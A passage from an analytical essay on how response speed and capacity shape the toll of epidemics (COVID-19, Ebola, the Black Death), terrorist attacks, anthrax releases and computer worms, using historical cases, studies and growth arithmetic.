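| Doubling time | Example | Doublings in 100 days | Doublings in 326 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | COVID-19 in many cities in early 2020 | 33 | 109 |
| 6 days | A disease that caution has slowed by half | 17 | 54 |
| 18 days | Ebola in Liberia in mid-2014 | 5.6 | 18 |
| 1 year | HIV in its first decades | 0.3 | 0.9 |

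If nothing slowed a disease that doubled every three days, one infection would become more than 8 billion in 33 doublings, or 99 days. By the time a vaccine arrived 100 days after the first case, almost nobody would be left to protect. The 100 days in CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* also start late, when the genome is released, and by then a virus has usually been spreading for weeks.

Suppose 1,000 people are infected when scientists publish the genome, and the goal is to limit total infections to 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, by the time a vaccine is ready. If the vaccine takes 100 days, infections must double no faster than every 6 days. If it takes 326 days, they must double no faster than every 20. Assuming each infection takes five days to lead to the next, these doubling times correspond to an Rt of about 1.7 and 1.2. For a disease with an R0 of 3, people and governments would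 therefore have to cut transmission by a little under half for 100 days, or by 60% for 326 days. A faster vaccine makes the task much easier, but other measures still have to slow the disease from the beginning.

Vaccinating a population also takes time. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, 56% of the world's population had received at least one dose, according to Watson and colleagues. If a vaccine were ready on day 100 but making and distributing enough of it took another year, most people would still rely on caution and quarantine for months.

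### When no vaccine arrives

Nobody has developed a vaccine against HIV. In April 1984, after researchers identified the virus, US health secretary Margaret Heckler said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. In 2009, a trial in Thailand found that one combination of vaccines reduced infections by about 31%, too little for general use, and later trials of other candidates failed. HIV mutates very quickly and inserts its genes into the cells it infects. Almost nobody clears it naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy.

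Drugs did much of what a vaccine would have done against AIDS, but slowly. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, about fifteen years after doctors described the first cases, and took another decade to reach many patients in Africa. More recently, a twice-yearly injection of lenacapavir has prevented almost all HIV infections in trials.

The record speed of vaccine development in 2020 may therefore be weak evidence of how quickly a vaccine could be made against the next pathogen, because the coronavirus turned out to be an easy target. If vaccines stopped most severe epidemics and failed completely against the rest, they would, like contact tracing, make the worst epidemics rarer without limiting how large they could become.

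### Full hospitals and missing staff

The Gamma variant may explain part of the rise in Manaus's fatality rate, but US evidence linking crowded hospitals to higher death rates predates Gamma. Kadri and colleagues (2021) studied about 144,000 COVID-19 patients at 558 US hospitals between March and August 2020. Patients admitted during the most extreme 1% of surges had about twice the odds of dying as similar patients in normal months, and the risk also rose during less extreme surges. They estimated that crowding could account for nearly a quarter of the deaths they studied. Some of the difference may arise because crowded hospitals admitted only the sickest people.

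Hospital saturation can raise the fatality rate only to the rate among people who receive no treatment. If hospitals prevent two deaths in three, losing all hospital care triples the toll. With alpha at 0.71, tripling the toll of the largest epidemics would make epidemics of those sizes about 2.2 times as common, but beyond that the tail would fall as steeply as before. Hospitals also do little to slow a disease that people mostly catch at home, at work or in crowds, so the rest of the response can continue when wards are full. Ebola is different because treatment units also isolate patients, and contagious people are sent home when the units are full.

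Epidemics also kill health workers. The WHO estimated that COVID-19 killed between 80,000 and 180,000 of the world's roughly 135 million health workers up to May 2021, so illness, quarantine and exhaustion took more staff out of work than death did. Ebola killed a much larger share in West Africa, including about 8% of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives, as Evans, Goldstein and Popova (2015) estimated. Training replacements takes years, so these losses outlast the epidemic.

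Damage in one country can weaken the response in others through trade. By April 2020, around 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization. A year later, the Delta wave in India led the Serum Institute of India to stop exporting vaccine for about eight months. COVAX had been counting on the institute for most of its early doses. Countries without vaccine factories lost their supply because of the epidemic in India, even though the factories there kept running. Watson and colleagues list supply shortfalls like these among the reasons COVAX missed its targets.

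### Violence against responders in Congo

A response can also fail because people attack it. Between August 2018 and June 2020, Ebola infected about 3,470 people in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo and killed 2,287. (*Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026) gives a lower count of 3,317 because it leaves out probable cases.) Health workers had tools that their colleagues in West Africa had lacked, including trials of effective treatments and the vaccine Ervebo, which they gave to over 300,000 people. Earlier in 2018, the country had ended an outbreak in the calmer west after 54 cases.

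The eastern outbreak took place among dozens of armed groups and people who distrusted the government. In a survey from September 2018, about a quarter of adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo believed the outbreak was not real (Vinck and colleagues, 2019). That December, the electoral commission excluded both cities from the presidential vote, citing Ebola, and protesters ransacked a centre for suspected patients. In February 2019, attackers burned down a treatment centre in Katwa and attacked another in Butembo, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that helped run them, withdrew its staff. WHO recorded around 400 attacks on health care in 2019.

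New cases rose from around 30 a week in February 2019 to more than 100 a week in late April. Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2019) built a timeline of violent events and used it in a model of transmission. They concluded that the violence slowed the isolation of patients and made vaccination less effective, and that cases would otherwise have declined. The timing supports this conclusion, although attacks and transmission may both have been worse where people trusted the authorities least.

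The 2026 Bundibugyo epidemic is in the same region and much larger. The table shows the official totals for Congo and the total's doubling time, based on growth since the previous date.

| Date in 2026 | Cases | Doubling time since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 19 days |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 39 days |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 69 days |
| End of November | 12,254 | 112 days |

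These numbers come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), Langtree, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a WHO update in October and RTTNews' *Ebola Death Toll In DR Congo Crosses 6,000* (2026). Total cases have risen almost in a straight line since August, by 450 to 500 a week, which implies an Rt close to 1, although AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) calls this the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history.

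A shortage of beds and laboratories can't explain why the Ebola epidemic in DR Congo continues. According to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by the organisations that run the response, laboratories increased from two to more than two dozen, and nearly 2,000 beds became available. In Bunia, the centre of the epidemic, new cases halved and many beds were empty. Yet two thirds of the people who died did so outside treatment centres, and the disease reached new areas as it subsided in old ones. Tribune Online's *Ebola outbreak kills over 5,400 in DR Congo as conflict hampers response* (2026) reports more than 80 attacks on health care since the outbreak began. After one armed attack killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, tracers lost track of more than 1,000 contacts.

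Uganda, where the same virus arrived from Congo, ended its outbreak in July after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to Langtree. It had far fewer infections, but its health workers could also reach every household.

In Congo, deaths rose from 18% of confirmed cases in early June to 48% by late August. This rise is not reliable evidence that care was overwhelmed. Many of the patients counted in June were still ill, and the early figure missed any later deaths among them. From August to October, the share stayed at 48%.

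Conflict in eastern Congo, most of which predates the epidemics, lowers the stopping rate at every size of outbreak. This makes the tail heavier, but it differs from saturation, in which damage itself weakens the response. Conflict and saturation overlap when the response provokes resistance, as cancelling the vote did, or when deaths and fear make an existing conflict worse. Researchers have not measured how much of the violence arises in these ways.

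### The Black Death and sixteenth-century Mexico

The Black Death killed a much larger share of the population than any modern epidemic. Estimates of its toll in Europe between 1347 and 1353 range from about a third of the population to the 60% that the historian Ole Benedictow proposed in 2004. The figure of 35% of the world's population in Cirillo and Taleb's list rests on such estimates, extended to regions with hardly any records. The places with surviving records may also not be typical. Izdebski and colleagues (2022) studied ancient pollen from 19 modern European countries and found that farming declined sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France and Germany, but was stable or growing in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe. If a large share of people had died there too, farming should have shrunk.

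Government continued in many badly affected places. England lost perhaps 40% to 50% of its people. King Edward III postponed Parliament in January 1349, but in June his council ordered workers to accept their old wages. Clerks on many estates kept recording which tenants had died and who took over their land. So many priests died that the Bishop of Bath and Wells told the dying to confess to a layperson, even a woman, if they couldn't find a priest. Elsewhere the damage was worse. Siena closed its courts for a time and never finished its new cathedral, and mobs in many German towns murdered Jews, whom they blamed for the plague.

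The English evidence shows that institutions can survive losing nearly half the population. It doesn't show that an epidemic response can, because medieval governments had little response to lose. They had no effective treatment or vaccine, and few of them tried to isolate the sick.

In Mexico, disease was one of several disasters. Smallpox arrived in 1520, during the Spanish conquest, and epidemics of a disease the Aztecs called cocoliztli followed in 1545 and 1576. Its cause is still uncertain, though Vågene and colleagues (2018) found a bacterium that causes a form of paratyphoid fever in victims buried in Oaxaca. Acuña-Soto and colleagues (2002) estimated that the 1545 epidemic alone killed between 5 and 15 million people, up to 80% of the native population.

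These tolls depend on how many people lived in central Mexico in 1519. Estimates run from about 5 million to the 25 million that the historians Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah proposed. Scholars agree much more closely that one to two million were left in the early seventeenth century. The population could therefore have fallen by anywhere from 60% to 96%, over eighty years and several epidemics.

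The conquest made each epidemic deadlier. The Spaniards and their allies besieged Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521 and cut off its water and food during or soon after the first smallpox epidemic. Survivors had to work in mines and on building sites, and officials later moved many villages into new towns. The friar Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, wrote that many people starved because whole households fell ill at once and nobody could make bread or care for the others. Measles had the same effect in Fiji in 1875. In such cases damage does weaken the response, and how much depends more on how many people are ill at once than on how many die in total.

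Even so, colonial officials went on collecting tribute throughout the collapse. Cook and Borah based much of their estimate on the resulting tax records.

Chinese records allow a rough test of whether other disasters make epidemics deadlier. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) coded 5,338 records of epidemics between 674 BC and 1911. For each additional record of famine in a year, the odds that the year's epidemics had severe rather than moderate consequences rose by 55%. The figure was 46% for floods and 23% for droughts. This fits the Mexican pattern, but the method may exaggerate the association. The study added up the severity of all records in a year, so years with more surviving documents score higher on both epidemics and famines. Epidemics can also cause famine by killing farmers. Adjusting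 for dynasty and epidemic severity removes only part of this problem.

### What kept working

Modern services have survived large epidemics. The 1918 influenza killed at least 20 million people, or 1.1% of the world's population, according to *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017). Fan and colleagues think the true figure was much higher, because otherwise India, with 18% of the world's people, would have had 73% of the deaths (14 million). American telephone companies asked customers to make only essential calls because so many operators were ill, and coal output fell, but national services did not collapse.

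During COVID-19, electricity and water supplies held almost everywhere. New York's grid operator housed some control-room staff on site for weeks to prevent infections. Outbreaks closed so many American meat plants that cattle and pig slaughter fell by about 40% in late April 2020, but it had nearly recovered by June. The number of hungry people rose by more than 100 million in 2020, according to an early estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, mainly because people lost income. World cereal stocks, equal to about 30% of a year's consumption, would have covered several months of disruption, but they are spread very unevenly among countries.

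COVID-19 is a weak test of whether essential workers would stay at their jobs, because most of the people it killed were past working age. A disease that killed 30% of the people it infected would frighten the staff of power stations and food warehouses far more. In a World Bank model that Fan and colleagues cite, a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would reduce world output by about 5%, and about 60% of this loss would come from people avoiding infection, not from illness or death. A more extreme scenario from other researchers reduced world income by over 12% and the income of lower-income countries by more than half. The caution that slows transmission therefore also keeps workers away from jobs that responders depend on.

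### Has anyone measured a threshold?

Response weakens as damage grows only if losses reduce capacity faster than emergency measures add to it. In Congo, laboratories and beds grew faster than cases. During COVID-19, governments added hospital beds, retrained staff and bought ventilators. The response therefore saturates if an epidemic grows faster than people can add capacity, or if it removes something they can't quickly replace, such as trained operators, fuel deliveries, or responders' willingness to go to work.

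A service could fail suddenly even if staff absence rose smoothly. Suppose a power station needs eight of its twelve qualified operators, and each is absent independently. If each has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance that fewer than eight turn up is 0.4%. At 30% it is 28%, and at 50% it is 81%. The real threshold would be higher, because grids have spare plants, operators can work longer shifts, and managers can isolate staff, as New York did. But absences would also be correlated, because colleagues infect each other and hear the same frightening news. Power, water, fuel and food deliveries also depend on one another.

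Researchers have estimated thresholds only for parts of the response. In Contreras and colleagues' model of Germany, the threshold for contact tracing was a few hundred new cases a day. For American hospitals, Kadri and colleagues found that deaths rose gradually, with no sharp limit. No study has measured the death toll or absence rate at which a modern country's basic services fail, because no modern country has reached it in an epidemic. The historical cases suggest that farming societies can keep some government going after a third to a half of their people die. Modern cities have better medicine and larger stocks, but they depend on continuous supplies that a medieval village did not need.

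Forecasts of pandemic losses usually ignore the possibility that basic services fail. Fan and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to past influenza pandemics and to modelled data for worse ones, and estimated an average of 720,000 deaths a year, most of them from rare, severe pandemics. Their curve has an alpha of 4/3, so in the far tail, pandemics ten times as severe are always about 21 times rarer. If basic services failed above some size, the true curve would flatten there. The six influenza pandemics since the 1700s for which Fan and colleagues give a range each killed less than 0.1% of the world's population, so they contain no information about where that would happen.

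## Terrorist attacks and the response to them

Most terrorist attacks end too quickly for a response to change their course, so police and intelligence agencies have to stop them in advance. But some attacks last for minutes, hours or days, and their death tolls depend partly on how quickly people react.

### Three attacks, hour by hour

On 11 September 2001, United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark at 8:42 a.m., more than 40 minutes late, according to WESA's *Timeline for United Airlines Flight 93* (2004). Other hijackers flew planes into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. A dispatcher warned Flight 93's pilots to beware of intruders, and they asked him to confirm the message. Hijackers attacked the cockpit two minutes later, at 9:28, CBS News reported.

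Passengers and crew then phoned people on the ground. In at least five calls they discussed the attacks on the World Trade Center, and one caller said they had voted on whether to rush the hijackers, according to the official findings reprinted in Vision's *9/11 Timeline*. The passengers attacked at 9:57, and the plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field about six minutes later, about 20 minutes' flight from Washington. The crash killed everyone on board but nobody on the ground. Military air defence learned of the hijacking four minutes after the crash.

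Before Flight 93, passengers had rarely fought back against hijackers. Brendan Koerner, who studied hundreds of hijackings in the 1960s and 1970s for a book, told History that he had never found a similar revolt. Passengers had expected airlines to give hijackers what they wanted. Those on Flight 93 stopped expecting this within half an hour, because they knew what had happened to the other planes.

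In Mumbai, ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba landed by boat on the evening of 26 November 2008 and split up. Two of them killed more than 50 people at the main railway station in the first hour or two. The others attacked a café, two luxury hotels and a Jewish centre. Police captured one of the station gunmen and fatally shot the other around midnight, but they lacked the weapons and training to retake the hotels. India's main counter-terrorism force was based near Delhi, over 1,000 kilometres away, and began operations the next morning. The last gunman held out until 29 November, almost 60 hours after the first shots. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) counts 175 deaths, apparently including nine gunmen. Live television coverage helped the attackers, because their handlers in Pakistan watched it and phoned them instructions.

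The attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 began at about 6:30 a.m. with a barrage of rockets. Thousands of attackers then crossed the border fence from Gaza in dozens of places. They overran army bases, including the headquarters of the division that guarded the border, so the soldiers who should have organised the response were fighting for their lives. In the village of Nir Oz, attackers killed or abducted about a quarter of its roughly 400 residents, and the first soldiers arrived only after the attackers had left, around midday. The army needed about two more days to regain control of the area. Some villages whose volunteer guards were armed and in position early, such as Nir Am, kept the attackers out.

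In all three cases, people already at the scene had the best chance of limiting the damage. On 7 October, responders also reached the limit of their capacity. However, the number of attackers and their weapons limited how fast they could kill, so deaths rose with delay, but not exponentially.

### Metal detectors and substitution

Between attacks, governments make targets harder to attack, monitor suspects and arrest plotters. They also prepare for the next attack. After the Mumbai attacks, for example, India stationed commandos in four more cities.

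The best-studied case of hardening is the screening of all American airline passengers with metal detectors, which began in January 1973. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that screening and a higher risk of capture had prevented between 41 and 67 hijackings by the end of 1976. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes a later analysis that combined five studies and found about six fewer hijackings per time period. Four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988, so the figure may not apply to modern airports. Part of the drop may also be due to an agreement between the United States and Cuba, made weeks after screening began, to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had wanted to go to Cuba.

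Hijackers may also have turned to other crimes. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of each type of attack from past numbers of all types, then tested whether these numbers shifted when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. According to the University of Alabama, where Enders worked, other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change.

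Screening may have reduced the harm even if the total number of attacks didn't change, because a hijacker threatens everyone on a plane, while a kidnapper usually threatens one person or a few. But the attacks that replace hijackings can also be deadlier. The 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, Russia, killed 333 people, far more than most hijackings did.

The evidence on fortified embassies is mixed. Sandler told NSF, the US science agency that funded the research, that fortification reduced attacks on embassies but led to more assassinations of officials and soldiers outside them. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada concluded that protecting embassies and diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on them. The review found almost no rigorous evaluations of counter-terrorism policies, some of which may have increased terrorism.

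Arrests have ended many terrorist groups. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that had ended without splintering, 43% had joined the political process, 40% had ended because police arrested or killed key members, and 7% had been defeated by military force (figures cited in Danzig, 2009, *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*). In a 2012 study of nearly 400 groups, Clauset and Gleditsch found that groups attacked more often as they grew and gained experience, but that their attacks did not become deadlier. This suggests that breaking up large groups makes attacks of every size rarer but does not reduce the share that are very deadly.

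### Fewer attacks or smaller ones?

Terrorists killed 3,577 people on US soil between 1975 and 2025, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Almost 3,000 of them died on 11 September 2001. A policy that stopped every other fatal attack in those 51 years would have prevented fewer than a fifth of the deaths.

The worldwide power law for deaths, with an alpha of 1.38 above 12 deaths, is less extreme but leads to a similar conclusion. If police prevented every attack that would have killed between 12 and 100 people, they would eliminate about 95% of attacks that would have killed at least 12 people, but only about 55% of the expected deaths from such attacks.

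Police may be better at stopping large plots than small ones, as in the earlier model of plots that grow while the state hunts for them. In August 2006, after months of surveillance, British police arrested a group that planned to blow up several transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. The plot could have killed well over 1,000 people. Investigators have much less to find when an attacker plans to act alone with a knife or a car.

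Recent data from Western countries are consistent with this. ASIS International's *Terrorism Trends Fueled by Sahel Conflicts, Western Lone Actor Attacks* reports that yearly attacks in the West fell by 70% between 2017 and 2024 and deaths by 90%, so deaths per attack fell by about two thirds. HSToday's *A Quarter Century After 9/11* describes American attacks in 2025 as increasingly reliant on simple weapons. But the decline began soon after a wave of attacks inspired or organised by Islamic State, including the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130 people. The group's defeat in Syria and Iraq may explain much of the decline. A single large attack could also reverse the trend. *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counted 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025, which killed 5,582 people, and the attack of 7 October 2023 alone killed more than a fifth as many.

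Milton (2025), in *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks*, used records from more than 100 countries between 1970 and 2020 to examine whether large attacks have different causes from small ones. His estimate of how common mass-casualty attacks are depended on how many casualties he required. Some characteristics of countries and groups were associated with both large and small attacks, and others with only one kind. A policy that reduces smaller attacks may therefore not address the causes of the largest ones.

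The casualty threshold, which some researchers have set at 25 and others at 100, affects what such a study can show. If both numbers refer to deaths, the power law implies that about 85% of the attacks above the lower threshold would kill fewer than 100 people, so results for the whole group would mostly describe medium-sized attacks. Raising the threshold brings the study closer to the worst attacks but leaves few cases to analyse. Milton's analysis is also exploratory and finds correlations, so it does not directly test whether counter-terrorism prevents the largest attacks.

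### Aum Shinrikyo

Chemical and biological weapons could in principle kill far more people than the guns and bombs behind most of these records. The group that tried hardest to use them was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with thousands of members, trained scientists and a great deal of money. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to cause mass deaths with biological agents. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from these attempts, and the authorities did not recognise them as attacks at the time, so the group could keep trying.

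In June 1994, Aum members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto. Seven people died soon afterwards and hundreds were ill. Police first suspected a local man who had reported the emergency and whose wife was among the victims. By the end of the year they had found chemical traces of sarin near one of Aum's compounds, but they did not raid it because they feared accusations of religious persecution and no single police force was responsible for the whole case.

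On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospitals. The group had expected police raids and attacked partly to disrupt them. Police raided its sites two days after the attack and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, in May. Followers who were still free tried another chemical attack at a Tokyo station that month, but staff stopped it before it killed anyone.

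The raids ended a programme that had aimed to produce sarin on a much larger scale. Police could act within two days only because they had already identified the group and planned the operation. They had failed to stop the group in the nine months after its attack in Matsumoto. The threat of a raid also prompted an attack, although hurried preparation probably kept the death toll down. Interrupting a plot may therefore make an attack smaller without preventing it.

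### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American media companies and politicians. The recovered letters were postmarked 18 September or 9 October. Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues (2002), in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, counted 22 cases of anthrax, 11 of them inhaled. Five people died, all from the inhaled form.

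The response to the first anthrax letters came too late for the people they infected. The first nine patients had fallen ill before a laboratory identified the bacteria on 3 October. When a Senate office opened one of the later letters on 15 October, its staff quickly received antibiotics. Of the 625 people tested, 28 had anthrax spores in their noses, but none of the Senate staff fell ill.

Postal workers were less well protected. Officials recommended antibiotics only for people directly exposed to the letters, and did not expect unopened letters to harm anyone who handled them. All five patients in the Washington area worked in postal facilities, and two of them died. The response, which was based on previous experience, therefore protected the intended victims but missed others at risk.

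About 32,000 people began taking antibiotics, and officials advised about 10,300 of them to complete a 60-day course. No more cases appeared at the sites where exposed people had started treatment. Most of the people treated would have stayed healthy anyway, but Jernigan and colleagues think treatment almost certainly prevented illness among the Senate staff. New York had started planning mass distribution of antibiotics in 1999, and *An Ounce of Prevention is a Ton of Work* (Blank, Moskin and Zucker, 2003) credits those plans with the city's rapid response to six separate incidents in 2001.

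A larger attack could quickly exhaust the response. Roughly 1,450 people started antibiotics for every person who fell ill. At the same ratio, an attack that made 10,000 people ill would require antibiotics for 14.5 million.

### Delay and queues after a large release

Wein, Craft and Kaplan (2003), in *Emergency response to an anthrax attack*, modelled a release that infects 1.49 million people in a city of 10.8 million. Antibiotics usually prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear, but patients with symptoms need intensive hospital care. In the model, people queue for antibiotics and for hospital treatment, and the number of staff limits how fast each queue moves.

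*Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack* (CIDRAP, 2003) reports that about 123,400 people would die if the response began 48 hours after the release. *A silent bomb* (Webb, 2003) puts the toll at about 70,000 if the attack were recognised after six hours, and at roughly twice the 48-hour figure if it were recognised after 4.8 days. Each day of delay in this range therefore adds between 30,000 and 45,000 deaths. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so delay doesn't multiply infections as it would with smallpox, and the number of people infected at the start limits the toll.

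Fast detection helped so little because people had to queue for antibiotics and hospital care. Eliminating the wait for antibiotics, either by giving them out before an attack or by using 7.5 times as many distributors, cut deaths by almost half. If every patient also received hospital care without waiting and staff gave priority by age or symptoms, fewer than 300 people died, but this required 75 times as many trained hospital workers. Bringing in 8,500 additional workers was more realistic and cut deaths by 90%.

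In *Modeling Tool for Decision Support during Early Days of an Anthrax Event*, Rainisch, Meltzer and colleagues (2017) instead assumed that hospitals had enough capacity for everyone but that many people would refuse antibiotics or stop taking them. Their example was an attack with 700 cases, based on an accidental release from a Soviet weapons facility in 1979 but ten times as large.

| Antibiotic campaign | Start after detection | Duration | Share who start antibiotics | Share who keep taking them | Deaths prevented |
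|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 day | 1 day | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Practical | 2 days | 2 days | 65% | 40% | 45% |
| Constrained | 2 days | 4 days | 40% | 25% | 23% |

The share of people who started antibiotics mattered more than any other feature of the campaign. Even if a city solved Wein and colleagues' staffing problem, many people could therefore still die because they didn't trust the advice. Even the ideal campaign did not prevent 30% of the deaths.

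Officials would also have to choose the scale of the response before they knew the scale of the attack. Using only the first day's cases, Rainisch and colleagues' tool projected about 27,600 cases instead of 700. With three days of data it projected 1,164 cases, and with four days it projected 750.

### Attackers who can strike again

These models describe a single release. In *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (2003), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that the greater danger is an attacker who can "reload", or soon attack again. Al-Qaeda could not promptly repeat the 11 September attacks because it had used up trained pilots who were willing to die and had lost the advantage of surprise. Passengers on Flight 93 fought back, the authorities grounded airliners, and a few months later passengers and crew overpowered a man who tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe.

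An attacker with a biological weapon might escape detection, keep a supply and strike other cities soon afterwards. Danzig thinks a nuclear attack by terrorists would be harder to repeat quickly. He therefore urged governments to plan for a campaign of attacks, which might use up their medicines, staff and public trust before the attacker ran out of weapons. CNAS (2007), an American think tank, argued that US preparations had improved the forensic work needed for long investigations but not the ability to stop an attacker quickly.

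The number of attacks depends on how long investigators need to find the attacker. Suppose an attacker strikes once a week and investigators have the same chance of stopping them every day. If investigators need a year on average, there will be about 53 attacks. If they need a month, there will be about five, and if they need two days, there will rarely be more than one. The probability of a campaign falls exponentially with its length, so this process alone does not create a power-law tail. But the average toll grows almost in proportion to the time investigators need.

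Later attacks in a biological campaign may be less deadly, because doctors recognise the disease sooner and people already have antibiotics. Each attack also gives investigators more evidence. But if supplies run out or exhausted staff stop coming to work, later attacks may be deadlier. No terrorist has yet carried out a sustained biological campaign, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

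The second mailing of anthrax letters, in October 2001, came three weeks after the first and six days after laboratory tests had revealed the attack, so detection did not deter the sender. The FBI did not publicly identify its suspect, an army scientist, until 2008, after he had killed himself. No further letters are known to have followed the second mailing, but this was not because the investigation had removed the attacker.

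## Computer worms and AI-run cyberattacks

Unlike anthrax, a computer worm spreads from victim to victim, copying itself without anyone's help, so one infected computer can start a very large outbreak. Worms spread much as diseases do, but infections from the fastest worms have doubled in seconds, while the fastest epidemics take days to double.

### An epidemic among machines

The best-known worms of the early 2000s picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever computer they found there. An attempt worked only if that computer had a particular software flaw. Infections grew exponentially at first, then slowed as fewer vulnerable computers were left to infect. This growth follows the same S-shaped logistic curve as a simple epidemic model in which nobody recovers.

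If each infected machine tries s addresses per second, and V of the A possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines, the initial growth rate is

g = s × V / A.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003. Each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second to infect others, and at least 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion internet addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. Multiplying the attempt rate by the vulnerable share of addresses gives a growth rate of 0.07 per second, or one doubling every ten seconds. The group's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), put the doubling time at 8.5 seconds.

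At that speed, one infection would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but Slammer took about ten minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines because its copies flooded the networks and slowed each other down. Code Red, a worm from July 2001 that also searched for targets at random, doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, it should have grown from one machine to 359,000 in about 11 hours, and it took less than 14. The logistic curve predicts a peak of about 1,700 new infections a minute, and CAIDA (2001), a research group that monitors internet traffic, observed more than 2,000.

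In the growth-and-stopping model, alpha exceeds 1 only if responders act within an average of 1.44 doubling times, which is 53 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for Slammer.

The equivalent of R0 is also very high. If administrators cleaned an infected machine after one day on average, a Code Red machine would infect about 27 others in a fully vulnerable population, and a Slammer machine about 7,000. The herd immunity threshold would be 96% for Code Red and 99.99% for Slammer. Partial patching still helps, because it shrinks V, which lowers both the growth rate and the maximum number of infections. If 90% of Slammer's targets had installed the fix in advance, the worm would have doubled every 85 seconds and infected about 7,500 machines, but it would still have finished spreading in under 20 minutes.

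### Four outbreaks

| Worm | Doubling time | Machines infected | Estimated loss | Fix available for | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 37 minutes | 359,000 | $2.6 billion, with later strains | 1 month | Few targets left, then a programmed stop |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | About $1 billion | 6 months | No targets left |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | 25 minutes or longer | 200,000 to 300,000 | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | 2 months | A researcher triggered a kill switch |
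| NotPetya, June 2017 | Not measured | Tens of thousands or more | $10 billion | 3.5 months | Few connected targets left |

The loss figures are rough. Moore, Shannon and claffy cite the Code Red figure as an estimate in *Code-Red*, and the others come from consultants, insurers' modellers and government officials who had to guess the value of lost working time.

Human response had little effect on the size of the first two outbreaks. Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, by which time it had reached most of its targets. Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but at its initial rate Slammer would have doubled more than 400 times in that hour, and Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters did nothing to limit the spread. The filters were easy to apply because Slammer used a channel that few essential services needed. Against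 a worm that used ordinary web traffic, similar filters could have done more harm than the worm.

WannaCry was ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Each copy first checked whether a certain web address existed, and shut itself down if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address about seven hours after the attack began, not knowing this would stop it. If WannaCry started from one machine and had infected 200,000 by then, infections doubled every 25 minutes. It probably grew more slowly, since it may have started from many machines and some of the 200,000 infections came after he registered the address.

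By the time a kill switch halted the WannaCry worm, it had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and the British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. In August 2018, 17 months after Microsoft had released the fix, a variant halted production at several factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The kill switch worked because the worm's author had left a weakness in it, so its success is poor evidence that responders could stop the next worm.

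NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had hidden the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya spread within company networks instead of searching the whole internet. According to *Wired*, one large Ukrainian bank lost its network in 45 seconds. The program reached other countries through international companies with offices in Ukraine. Microsoft at first counted fewer than 20,000 infected machines, but the shipping company Maersk alone later had to reinstall 45,000.

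In all four cases the software company had published a fix before the attack, but too few people had installed it. NotPetya could also infect machines that had the fix, using passwords taken from a neighbouring machine that didn't.

### Why the losses were not larger

NotPetya, often called the most expensive cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, or about 0.01% of world output in 2017. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, a loss more than 200 times as large, and COVID-19 also killed millions. Cyberattacks have killed few people. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no increase in deaths in English hospitals during WannaCry, although they called this a crude measure of harm. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for elderly and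 disabled people.

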